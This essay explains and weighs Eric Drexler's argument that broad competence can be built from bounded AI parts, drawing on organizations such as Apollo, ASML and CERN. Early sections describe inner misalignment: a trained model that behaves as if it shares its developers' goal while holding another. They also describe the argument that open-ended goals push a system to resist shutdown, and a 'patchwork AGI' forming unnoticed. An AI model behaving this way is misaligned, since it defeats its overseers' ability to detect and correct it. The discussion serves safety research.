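# Human organizations as evidence that general competence can be assembled from bounded parts

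## What does the argument from human organizations claim?

The argument from human organizations belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Firms, government agencies, armies and research collaborations regularly do things that none of their members could do alone or even fully understand. Some AI researchers conclude that very broad competence does not require one general mind, and that engineers could assemble it from limited parts that people can inspect. Here, an organization is a lasting group whose members hold different roles and work toward results that others credit to the group. A member is any person or AI system that fills a role.

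The argument comes mainly from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology who later worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026, he illustrates it with spaceflight. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operating units carry out tasks with fixed scopes and budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. Nobody understands the whole programme and no single agent runs it, "yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon." Drexler proposes organizing AI systems in the same way.

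### Why avoid a single mind at the centre?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their billions of internal numbers, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well. The result often works very well, but nothing indicates what each number does. An opaque learned core is a single trained system of this kind that supplies most of an AI system's competence and whose inner workings people cannot read. In an AI travel agent with a search tool, a calendar and a payment form, the language model is the opaque learned core, because removing it would leave only the tools and the code that connects them.

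Researchers disagree about how opaque such systems are. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the team studying the insides of models at the AI developer Anthropic had moved away from trying to explain them fully, toward work that can help with safety sooner. The team did so partly because more of the reasoning in newer models happens internally, rather than in written text that people can check. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a much more optimistic working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are tangled, and can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If that holds up, there is much less reason to avoid a learned core, although knowing what single neurons respond to is not enough to know the goals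 of the whole system.

That second kind of knowledge matters because of inner misalignment, where a trained system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how this could happen. Training is a search for a model that scores well on some objective. The resulting model may itself be a "mesa-optimizer", which searches through possible plans and evaluates them against an objective of its own. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) accordingly defines inner alignment as the problem of getting the model's objective to match the one used in training.

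The procedure doesn't guarantee a match, because a score reflects behavior and two different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose developers train a robot to leave mazes, and the exit in every training maze is a green door. A robot that wants to leave and one that wants to reach green doors will earn identical scores. They will behave differently only in a building where the green door isn't the exit. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a capable system that learns to act as if it shared its developers' goal while holding another, since more testing of the same kind would not expose it.

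A system of bounded parts seems to avoid both problems. Its designers at least know the structure they built, including which part receives which information and which part may spend money. A part that works for an hour on a fixed budget also has little opportunity to act on a wrong goal. Drexler relies heavily on this last point. Safety researchers have long argued that almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Drexler replies that finishing an assignment on time and under budget is not an open-ended goal, so it gives the system no such reason.

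Waites (2026) points out in *Artificial Organisations* that human institutions do not count on every member sharing the organization's aims. They have auditors check accounts that other people prepared, and they split duties so that no one person can carry out a fraud alone.

### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has five lines.

1. Organizations achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone.
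2. Those members are bounded.
3. So broad competence need not sit in one mind.
4. AI systems can fill the roles in an organization much as people do.
5. So broadly competent AI does not need an opaque learned core.

The move to line 3 relies on an existence proof: a real case which shows that something is possible, without showing that it is easy or that another route would also work. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. They settled that it could happen, and left open whether a machine could do it. (The would-be aviators who copied the flapping mostly regretted it.)

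A small calculation illustrates the first three lines. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) imagine an economy in which each worker has a score for coding and a score for writing. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score *a* and average writing score *b*, *L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*). A low score in either skill pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, so a coder working alone has a competence of only 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, as does a lone writer. In a firm with equal numbers of each, both averages are 5, so the firm's competence is also 5. This is nearly three times the competence of any member alone, a result Imas, Koh and Legg call mosaic intelligence.

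The model also includes two coordinators, who score 1 on both tasks and would come last on any individual test. Adding them to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 units to 182, because they make it possible to work in larger teams.

The members of this imaginary economy are narrow, so the model shows that narrow parts can together do more than any one of them can alone. But the work in it requires only two skills, both known in advance. General competence also requires the capacity to succeed at a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including new ones.

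Line 4 has considerable recent support among researchers at Google DeepMind, though some of them are uneasy about it. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) credit Drexler and describe a "patchwork AGI". They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, one agent is asked for a financial report. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trend. The first then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. The paper compares this arrangement to a research institution that handles problems no lone polymath could.

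But they present this as a danger as well as a possibility. A patchwork AGI might form by itself in a network of commercial agents, and people might not notice. Anyone who accepts the argument from organizations has to accept this danger too, because if modest parts can add up to broad competence, limiting what each part can do is not enough to limit the whole system.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use organizations differently, as a benchmark. They define a superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large organizations of people, and they describe a large collective of AI agents as one of four routes to it. The agents in that collective are already AGIs, so this route still requires general minds.

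The argument's last step is its weakest, because line 3 concerns one mind while line 5 concerns an opaque learned core. A company has no central mind, but each employee's brain is an opaque learned system. Organizing people distributes that opacity without removing any of it. Line 5 follows only if the AI members are readable, or so limited that it hardly matters whether anyone can read them. If copies of one large model fill every role, a single trained system still supplies most of the competence, so the opaque core remains.

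### Four ways to bound a part

The argument depends heavily on what "bounded" means in line 2. A part can be limited in what it can see, what it is allowed to do, how long it works, or what it is able to do.

Limits on information are common at work. A scientist who reviews a paper often does not know who wrote it, and in a double-blind drug trial neither doctor nor patient knows who got the real pill. Limits on authority are just as common. A shop assistant may refund twenty dollars but must call the manager for two hundred. A juror's role is limited in time, since it lasts for only one trial. A pocket calculator is limited in ability, since it multiplies faster than any accountant but cannot deal with a missing receipt.

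Line 2 is plainly true of the first three limits, since every organization of any size restricts what its members see, what they may decide and how long they hold a task. It is doubtful for the fourth, because the reviewer, the shop assistant and the juror can all cook dinner, calm a child, learn a new trade and notice when their instructions make no sense. Their limits come from their roles, which leave most of their abilities unused.

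Organization theory starts from the idea that everyone's ability is, in one sense, limited. Waites traces this idea to James March and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1958 that people have too little attention, memory and computing capacity to solve complex problems alone. Such limits differ from narrowness, because the members of March and Simon's organizations can lack time and working memory without being restricted in which subjects they can think about.

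A recent version of the argument that does not rely on Drexler has a similar gap. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) hold that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They add that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, regardless of who fills them. In both examples, the people have limited information and authority. The scribe lacked a view of the whole, but he could read, count, and presumably deal with a farmer who lied about his harvest. A courtroom can change judges without trouble as long as each new judge can do the job.

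*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends line 2 more boldly and addresses the fourth sense directly. On this account, human expertise has always been narrow. Chess champions and surgeons succeed by accumulating patterns from their own field, and if that counts as intelligence in people, it should count in machines. Millions of specialized modules for areas such as eye disease, supply chains and legal documents would then amount to general intelligence. This may well be right about how experts perform within their field, but it leaves open what happens when a task fits no module. In human firms so far, a person with general abilities works out what sort of problem it is and who could learn to handle it.

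### How Drexler's version changed

Drexler's own account of the parts has shifted over the years, and the shift runs along exactly this line.

Drexler set out the first full version in a 2019 report on what he called Comprehensive AI Services. Much of the field then pictured advanced AI the way the philosopher Nick Bostrom had in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as a single agent with its own goals. In a 2019 review of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander described Drexler's alternative as a future that might hold a vast collection of services, each far better than any human at its own job. Each service's abilities would be limited, so nobody could ask the one that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket.

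In the 2019 report, Drexler cited human organizations as evidence that general competence can be assembled from bounded parts. He observed that superhuman competence already exists in organizations that divide up knowledge and labor, and he saw reasons for this that would apply to machines as well. Chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers can train in parallel because their subjects barely depend on one another, and whoever coordinates them at a chemical plant needs only a little of what each knows. A single black box that did all their jobs would still divide the labor internally, where nobody could see it.

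He also cited a 2017 translation system in which one component passed fragments of sentences to a pool of small expert networks. This is good evidence that dividing labor helps, but rather poor evidence that the parts will be readable, because the experts' specialties developed during training and nobody chose them.

Alexander raised a lasting doubt about whether bounded parts can handle tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle such tasks with common sense drawn from thousands of unrelated subjects. Drexler's answer, as Alexander relays it, was that a system with broad knowledge and the ability to reason across fields could still be a service without being an agent. That may be true, but such a service would no longer have much of a limit on its abilities.

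By 2023 a single large language model could write code, summarize contracts and plan a holiday. That year, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* restated the argument in terms of roles. Some models propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps on a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors guide revisions. Drexler contrasted this with a unitary agent whose goals and plans are internal and possibly secret. He cautioned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence." Large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles.

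Readers who commented on the post asked where the capabilities would come from and how the mesa-optimizer problem would appear in an open agency. One pointed out that parts might come under pressure to win bigger budgets. The caveat is more or less an answer to the question about capabilities, since they come from the large models in the roles, and safety researchers cannot yet interpret such models.

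In his later essays, Drexler goes further in the same direction. The 2019 services had limits on ability, but he now relies almost entirely on limits on information, authority and time. In January 2025 he published "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*, and wrote in the subtitle that people don't have to trust entities smarter than themselves. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that the pattern "scales freely to superintelligent-level capabilities in every role". Trust is to come from the structure, which he expects to be more transparent than a single agent and to make it hard for its parts to collude.

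### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who cite the Moon landing may be drawing either of two conclusions. The weak one is that general competence can, in principle, come from bounded parts with no single general mind at the centre. The strong one is that building AI this way is practical, and safer than building a single general system.

An existence proof from human organizations can support only the weak conclusion, and even that depends on what "bounded" means. The strong conclusion needs evidence that AI members would work together well, and that the whole would compete on price and performance with one big model doing the job alone. Imas and colleagues judge current models "still fairly poor at coordinating". Tomašev and colleagues think the assembly makes more economic sense, since a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and cheap specialists are often good enough. Alexander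 suspected the opposite, because if an agent does the job better than a set of services, somebody will eventually build the agent.

It is unclear how much of this Drexler means to assert. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes him as mapping what people could build, which is not quite a forecast or a recommendation. Cotton-Barratt also lists questions that Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents anyway and what follows from the trend toward very large models that only a few companies can afford. Mapping what could be built fits the weak conclusion. But *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also says that AI in these roles can be steadier and easier to steer than people are, and that more trust is justified as a result, which is the strong conclusion or very close to it.

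Critics have three main objections. First, the members of every human organization are general intelligences, so the Moon landing may show only what general minds can do when organized. Second, organizations develop goals that nobody gave them, so a structure of well-behaved parts could still pursue the wrong goal as a whole. Third, delegation keeps failing in human organizations because the person who carries out a task often knows or wants something different from the person who assigned it.

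## What can organizations do that no member can, and where do they fall short?

The argument's first premise, that organizations achieve things none of their members could achieve alone, is accepted in all three objections. This could be true just because nobody lives long enough, as with building a cathedral by hand. The premise matters more if nobody has enough knowledge either, because then the organization adds competence as well as labor.

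### Four organizations and their best-informed members

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to Works in Progress' *The World's Most Complex Machine*. Silicon Canals reports that the young company could not afford to make every part itself, so it focused on designing the whole machine and relied on outside firms for many of the most specialized parts. ASML reported 5,100 suppliers in its 2025 annual report. The company's *Our business strategy* attributes a light source it demonstrated in April 2025 to 25 years of engineering.

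The engineers who design the complete machine probably know the most about it. They know what each major part must do and how precisely it must fit, but not how to make many of those parts. The mirrors, for example, come from the German optics company Zeiss, and nobody at ASML could simply take over the polishing.

NASA's Apollo program, which landed people on the Moon in 1969, needed far more people. NASA's workforce peaked at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in its own centers and 10,000 in universities, according to its *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, so about nine in ten worked for contractors. The program cost $25.4 billion and achieved its goal eight years after President Kennedy announced it. The command module, which carried the crew, had about two million parts, compared with fewer than 2,000 in a car at the time, according to NASA's *Apollo Facts*.

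Few people knew more about the rocket than Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA center that developed it. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* describes his "dirty hands" philosophy, under which the center kept its own laboratories and workshops so that managers stayed close to the engineering. Even so, von Braun at first favored a different route to the Moon from the one that worked. His center's engineers wanted to assemble or refuel the spacecraft in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at another NASA center, campaigned for leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. Von Braun came to support Houbolt's plan in 1962.

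The Allied landings in Normandy on June 6, 1944 took more than a year to plan, starting in the spring of 1943 with a staff under the British general Frederick Morgan. On the first day about 156,000 troops landed by sea and air, supported by nearly 7,000 vessels and more than 11,000 aircraft. Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, knew where and when the attack would come, but security rules kept this from nearly everyone who would carry it out. Eisenhower could not judge the weather himself, so he relied on the chief meteorologist, James Stagg, who had to reconcile forecasts from three teams that often disagreed. On Stagg's advice Eisenhower postponed the landings by a day. He also wrote a short statement taking the blame in case they failed. The planners had expected weaker German troops behind Omaha Beach than the Americans met there.

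The scientific case comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Two collaborations there, ATLAS and CMS, run separate detectors on the same collider. In 2012 both found a particle that looked like the long-predicted Higgs boson, and in 2015 they published a joint paper that pooled their data to measure its mass. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) noted that only 9 of the paper's 33 pages describe the experiment and its data. The rest list the contributors, because the teams see no fair way to divide the credit.

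*Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015), by the ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, gives a mass of 125.09 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton, with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV. The most precise of the four measurements it combined had an uncertainty of 0.34 GeV. Pooling the measurements helped partly because the two detectors use different technologies and separate teams calibrate them, so most of their systematic errors are unrelated. The calculation also had to allow for about 300 other quantities that could shift the result, such as small errors in how a detector registers a photon's energy.

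More than 3,000 physicists from 174 institutes in 38 countries took part in building the ATLAS detector, according to *Generating Knowledge in a Connected World* (Boisot, 2010). Fabiola Gianotti, who had led ATLAS, told Neal Hartman, an engineer on the experiment, that there was no mastermind behind the Higgs discovery (*Who Really Found the Higgs Boson*, Nautilus, 2014). About 100 physicists analyzed just one of the ways the particle can decay, and more than 600 worked on the Higgs analysis as a whole. Marumi Kado, who helped run the statistical analysis that confirmed the discovery, called that final step "actually quite simple" and attributed most of the success to 25 years of designing, building and calibrating the detector. So Kado, one of the people closest to the result, had to take on trust most of what made it reliable. ATLAS's resource coordinator, who kept a four-inch binder of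 who had contributed what, also called the troops "the real experts" in an interview with ASK Magazine (*Model for Collaboration*, 2013).

Large teams produce results that no single expert in them fully understands, so it is unclear who, if anyone, knows the result. John Hardwig called this the problem of epistemic dependence in 1985, as *Crowdsourced science* (2016) recounts. One reply is that the group knows it. In logic, a group has distributed knowledge of everything that follows from its members' combined knowledge. If one engineer knows that a part weighs 40 kilos and another knows that the crane can lift only 30, the two have distributed knowledge that the crane can't lift the part, even if they have never spoken. But somebody still has to bring the two facts together to keep the part from falling, and much of what an organization adds is a way of doing that.

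### Is this general competence?

Each of the four organizations did something that no member had the time or the knowledge to do alone, but none did a wide range of things. NASA could land two people on the Moon in 1969, but it could not have run a restaurant chain well. At any given moment, most organizations have less general competence than their members, who keep the abilities their roles don't use.

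Organizations can acquire more competence by hiring and reorganizing. By the year of the Moon landing, NASA's workforce had shrunk by 190,000 from its peak, and according to the agency's own history, it changed its organization whenever developments surprised it. In a study Hartman describes, the business professor Donald Marchand found that ATLAS, which normally ran on persuasion and consensus, temporarily became more top-down when factories around the world had to make thousands of identical components. ATLAS also set up a task force to document why another detector layer couldn't fit into a 9-millimeter gap. The task force instead designed a layer that fit, and the collaboration installed it in 2014.

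With enough money and time, a firm that can hire anyone can do nearly anything that people know how to do. This generality is real, but it is slow. A person can turn from a spreadsheet to a crying child in seconds, whereas a company entering a new business needs months to find the people and longer to get them working together. The firm's generality also depends on abilities that its new members already had.

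The whole economy is much broader than any firm. It feeds cities, makes films and builds machines like ASML's. But it isn't an organization in the sense used here, because nobody can give it an assignment and its participants don't work toward results credited to a single group. A government at war probably comes closest to combining breadth with direction, since it may run armies, rationing, shipping and research at once, but its breadth still comes from many agencies that each do a few things.

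Psychologists have also studied group ability by giving the same small group many different tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency statisticians summarize as a general factor of intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. One factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well groups later did on a more complex task (checkers against a computer in one experiment, an architectural design problem in the other), and did so better than the intelligence of the average member or the cleverest one. Groups tended to score higher when members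 were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more evenly.

Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalyzed published data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and argued that the general factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the individual tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups that barely tried, and so did badly at everything, could create the appearance of a general ability. This matters a good deal in laboratory studies, where participants' jobs don't depend on how well they do.

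Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) replied with much more data in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and it predicted performance on tasks they had not used to calculate it. How well a group collaborated predicted its score better than the skill of its members did. A sample this large makes the factor hard to dismiss, but two of the researchers had also worked on the 2010 study, so the confirmation is not independent.

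These results are only loosely relevant to firms and agencies, because the groups were tiny, worked together for only a few hours and had no lasting division of roles. The studies also rank groups against other groups, and a group can have more of a broad ability than another group without being able to do a wider range of things than any one of its members. The studies do support the narrower idea that how people work together affects what they can do, separately from how able each person is.

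### Fast, many or better

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed a human mind. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals and not just quicker.

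An article by AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, applies these categories to corporations. They come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's groups. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be split into pieces small enough for one person. But it can't write an operating system in one minute, however many people it employs.

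Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains this limit with a distinction from computer networking. Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given period, and latency is how long one item takes to pass through it. A hard drive sent by post has high throughput but also very high latency. Organizations likewise get through huge amounts of work but often take weeks to answer a letter.

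Extra members also help less when some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers express this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in sequence, the rest splits perfectly among *n* workers, and coordination takes no time, the job gets done 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as with one worker. When a tenth of the work is sequential, ten workers are about 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand are about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can be ten times as fast.

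### Can a team outthink its best member?

The quality of an organization's work is harder to judge than its speed. Miles argues that a company that had to win at a strategy game such as StarCraft would hire the best player it could find and play about as well as that player. Several fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to a single excellent one. On this view, specialization lets a team do more kinds of things than any individual can, but doesn't make it much better than the best individual at any one of them.

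A team can still collect ideas from everyone and use the best, and Miles built a toy model of this. Suppose the quality of each person's idea varies around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The best idea then has an expected quality of about 111 in a team of two, 131 in a team of ten, 150 in a team of a hundred and 165 in a team of a thousand. (Miles gives lower figures, but they flatten out in the same way.) For a team of *n* people, the expected quality of the best idea cannot exceed 100 + 20√(2 ln *n*), which grows very slowly.

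Even this is generous, because it assumes that people's ideas are unrelated and that somebody recognizes the best one. Miles's example of an idea people would not have recognized is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. A company of human Go players would probably have voted it down.

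Miles's main evidence about strategy is a 1999 chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the World Team, which anyone with an internet connection could join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the event, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov moved every other day, and the team had about a day to vote on its reply. Four players aged 14 to 19 coached the team, each recommending a move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

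Voting alone would probably have gone much worse. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd that simply voted. This time, some voters organized themselves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), written by two participants, reports that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

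Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach who was the US women's champion, connected the two groups. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she writes that none of the other coaches seemed interested in working with the board. On move 10 she proposed a move that nobody was known to have played in that position, and Kasparov later called it "an important contribution to chess". She also kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each. The team played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

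The game was very close. Computers have since proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with perfect play. Then the team's coordination began to fail. On move 51 voters narrowly rejected the bulletin board's choice, and some people claimed to have swung the result by stuffing the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but a team member named Martin Sims then cast 5 percent of the votes in a later round by himself. On move 58 an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation until after many people had voted, and the team chose a move that the board's analysts already knew would lose.

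The decisive error came before the email, on move 54, when the team followed Krush's advice and rejected a suggestion from another coach, Étienne Bacrot, that would have held the draw. Better communication wouldn't have helped much there, because the analysts who had studied the position most closely had misjudged it.

Miles counts the game as a failure to combine many minds into a better one. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen draws nearly the opposite lesson, that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any member. Every player on the World Team was weaker than Kasparov, and most were vastly weaker. Together they still nearly held him to a draw, even though he read their discussions during the game. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Krush's tree, which saved people from repeating each other's work.

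A tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought that the crowd mattered little, because a small group of strong players worked out the moves and everyone else sensibly followed. A day per move also narrows the gap between a champion and other experts, since everyone can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. The commenter guessed that three ordinary grandmasters conferring at that pace would be favorites against Kasparov. If that is right, Miles's rule fails for small expert teams with time to think, but on the evidence of this game it is only a guess. Both sides also used chess programs, and Kasparov had human advisers, so the game is not a clean test of either view.

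Later games have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a former champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024, according to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with 143,000 people who had five coaches. Carlsen said the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", according to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The crowd had also come within 700 votes of giving away a piece on move five. Crowds with good coaches can evidently play at close to the best player's level, but none of these games shows a crowd playing better.

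The most extreme claim about quality is AISafety.info's argument that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably fail to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because Einstein was thinking on a qualitatively higher level. This is a thought experiment that nobody can test, and Einstein had help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who knew the geometry the theory needed. Still, it seems plausible that the hard part was seeing the problem in a new way, and it is difficult to say how ten thousand people would divide that up.

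Peter Higgs predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 after what one founder of ATLAS described to Hartman as a few weeks' work, and François Englert and Robert Brout reached the same result independently. Finding the particle took thousands of people and decades. Gianotti would object to crediting only the theorists with genius, since building the detectors required inventiveness from many people every day. But those inventions solved thousands of fairly separate problems, whereas the prediction was a single idea that a few people could each understand in full.

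### Which limits would remain with different members?

Some of these limits come from the members being human. People read, talk and type slowly, so their organizations react slowly. These organizations can only propose ideas that people can have, and usually adopt only those that people can recognize as good. Faster or more capable members would ease both limits, which is why Genewein and colleagues can treat a collective of AI agents as a way to surpass what the largest human organizations can do.

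Other shortfalls come from dividing the work itself. Members must pass information to one another, and it can arrive late or not at all, as happened with Krush's email. Someone must also choose among rival suggestions, and may choose badly even when a better one is available. AI members could send messages faster and vote only once each, but they would still have to decide whom to believe about move 54. Some steps of a task must also be done in order, whoever does them, so Amdahl's law limits how much adding members can speed up the work, for machines as well as for people.

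The quality limit matters most for the argument from organizations. If a team's best idea is usually about as good as its best member's, then a designer who needs exceptional ideas from an AI organization must include at least one exceptional member. That member could still be bounded in other ways, with little information, little authority and a short deadline.

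## How do members with limited views add up to a competent whole?

Bounded members who divide a task must also pass information to one another and choose between conflicting suggestions. Organizations stay competent by keeping this extra work small. They split tasks into pieces that barely affect one another, and they send only the hard problems to the people who know most. Prices and standard procedures let each member act without learning most of what the others know, and duplicating work helps catch many mistakes.

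### Pieces that barely affect one another

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the advantage of working in pieces with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus's watches hold together only when complete, so an unfinished one falls apart whenever he puts it down, and he has to start again. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts each, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

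Suppose each man has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed. The probability of this is 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043, so he succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to put together 111 units for each watch, but he finishes each one on the first attempt with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

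To get *n* parts in a row at this rate of interruption, a watchmaker has to add (0.99^−*n* − 1) / 0.01 parts on average, counting the ones that go to waste. That comes to about 2.3 million for each of Tempus's watches. For Hora it is 10.6 per unit, or about 1,170 per watch, which makes him roughly 2,000 times as fast. If a part takes six seconds to add, Hora finishes a watch in two hours and Tempus needs nearly two years of eight-hour working days. (Simon's quicker calculation gave 4,000 times, mainly because he counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts' work, when most of them run to the full ten.)

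Organizations face interruptions too, as people leave, budgets shrink and priorities change. Finished pieces survive these better than one huge half-finished job. Simon also applied the idea to empires. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the large units he had put together, but no further.

The story works only if a watch can be divided into stable units. Simon calls systems that divide well "nearly decomposable". Their parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, the others affect it only through some total or average, so their details don't matter.

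Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at the same temperature. Once the first few hours have passed, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

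A company's accountants talk to one another all day, and perhaps once a month they tell the engineers how much is left in the budget. The engineers can plan with that figure without seeing any invoices. A member with a narrow view can still make good decisions because most of what lies outside that view matters only in summary, and somebody can send the summary.

Simon noted that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, even though hardly any of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable. His explanation was that complicated things built from stable units are the ones that have had time to form. He also suggested that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that don't divide this way. The same bias could affect the argument from organizations. Moon landings and chip-making machines are famous because organizations succeeded at them, and perhaps they succeeded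 partly because these projects divide unusually well.

Pieces are also much more useful when people can test each one separately. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can test only complete combinations would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar would need only about 500. Rocket engineers get similar feedback when they fire an engine on a test stand before the rocket is built, but someone planning a company's ten-year strategy gets none for ten years.

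### Sending up the hard problems

Even when a task divides well, some members will meet problems they can't solve. In a 2000 paper, *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, the economist Luis Garicano modeled how organizations handle these problems. In his model, each worker meets one problem per period. Training is expensive, so workers learn to solve only the common problems and take the rest to a manager, who spends a fixed amount of time on each question.

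If workers solve a share *s* of their problems and each question takes up a fraction *h* of the manager's period, one manager can serve 1 / (*h*(1 − *s*)) workers. Suppose that workers solve 80 percent of their problems and each question takes 0.1 of a period. Fifty workers then bring ten questions, which fill the manager's time. If the workers learn to solve 90 percent, each worker brings half as many questions, so the manager can serve 100 workers.

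Managers can also pass problems up. If they answer three-quarters of the questions that reach them, only 5 percent of all problems go further. A director who also needs 0.1 of a period per question can then serve 200 workers and their four managers, dealing with the ten hardest of every 200 problems. Every worker has access to the rarest solutions, although only one of the 205 people has had to learn them.

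These layers make sense mainly when it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem. If every problem arrived with a label, a clerk could send it straight to the right specialist. Hospitals use both methods. A patient with a broken arm goes directly to the bone surgeons, while one who has felt tired for months sees a general doctor first and sees a specialist only if that doctor is stumped.

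The balance between asking and learning depends on how much time and effort each takes. If a question takes only 0.05 of a period, because the worker can send a photograph instead of fetching the manager, one manager can serve 100 workers who solve 80 percent of their problems, and there is less reason to train them further. When training is easier, workers learn more and ask less.

In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimated the benefit of this arrangement by fitting a later version of the model to data on the earnings and organization of US lawyers. They concluded that dividing legal problems by difficulty raises output by at least 30 percent, compared with lawyers in the same office who don't divide them. Patterns in pay and staffing generally fitted the model's predictions. But they did not observe any firm switching from one arrangement to the other, so the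 30 percent estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

Garicano's model assumes, rather generously, that workers always know whether they have solved a problem. Suppose instead that they wrongly believe they have solved half of the problems that are too hard for them. The manager would then receive half as many questions and could support twice as many workers, so the firm would look more efficient, but it would give wrong answers to one problem in ten. The model also assumes that everyone has the same goal, as does team theory in economics.

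### Prices as summaries

Asking a manager works between people who know each other, but prices can coordinate people who have never met, as the economist Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek opposed central planning mainly because no planner could collect the necessary knowledge. Some of that knowledge is scientific, and a committee of experts might well have it. But a great deal concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave most of this out, because compiling them requires lumping together things that differ in ways that matter on the spot.

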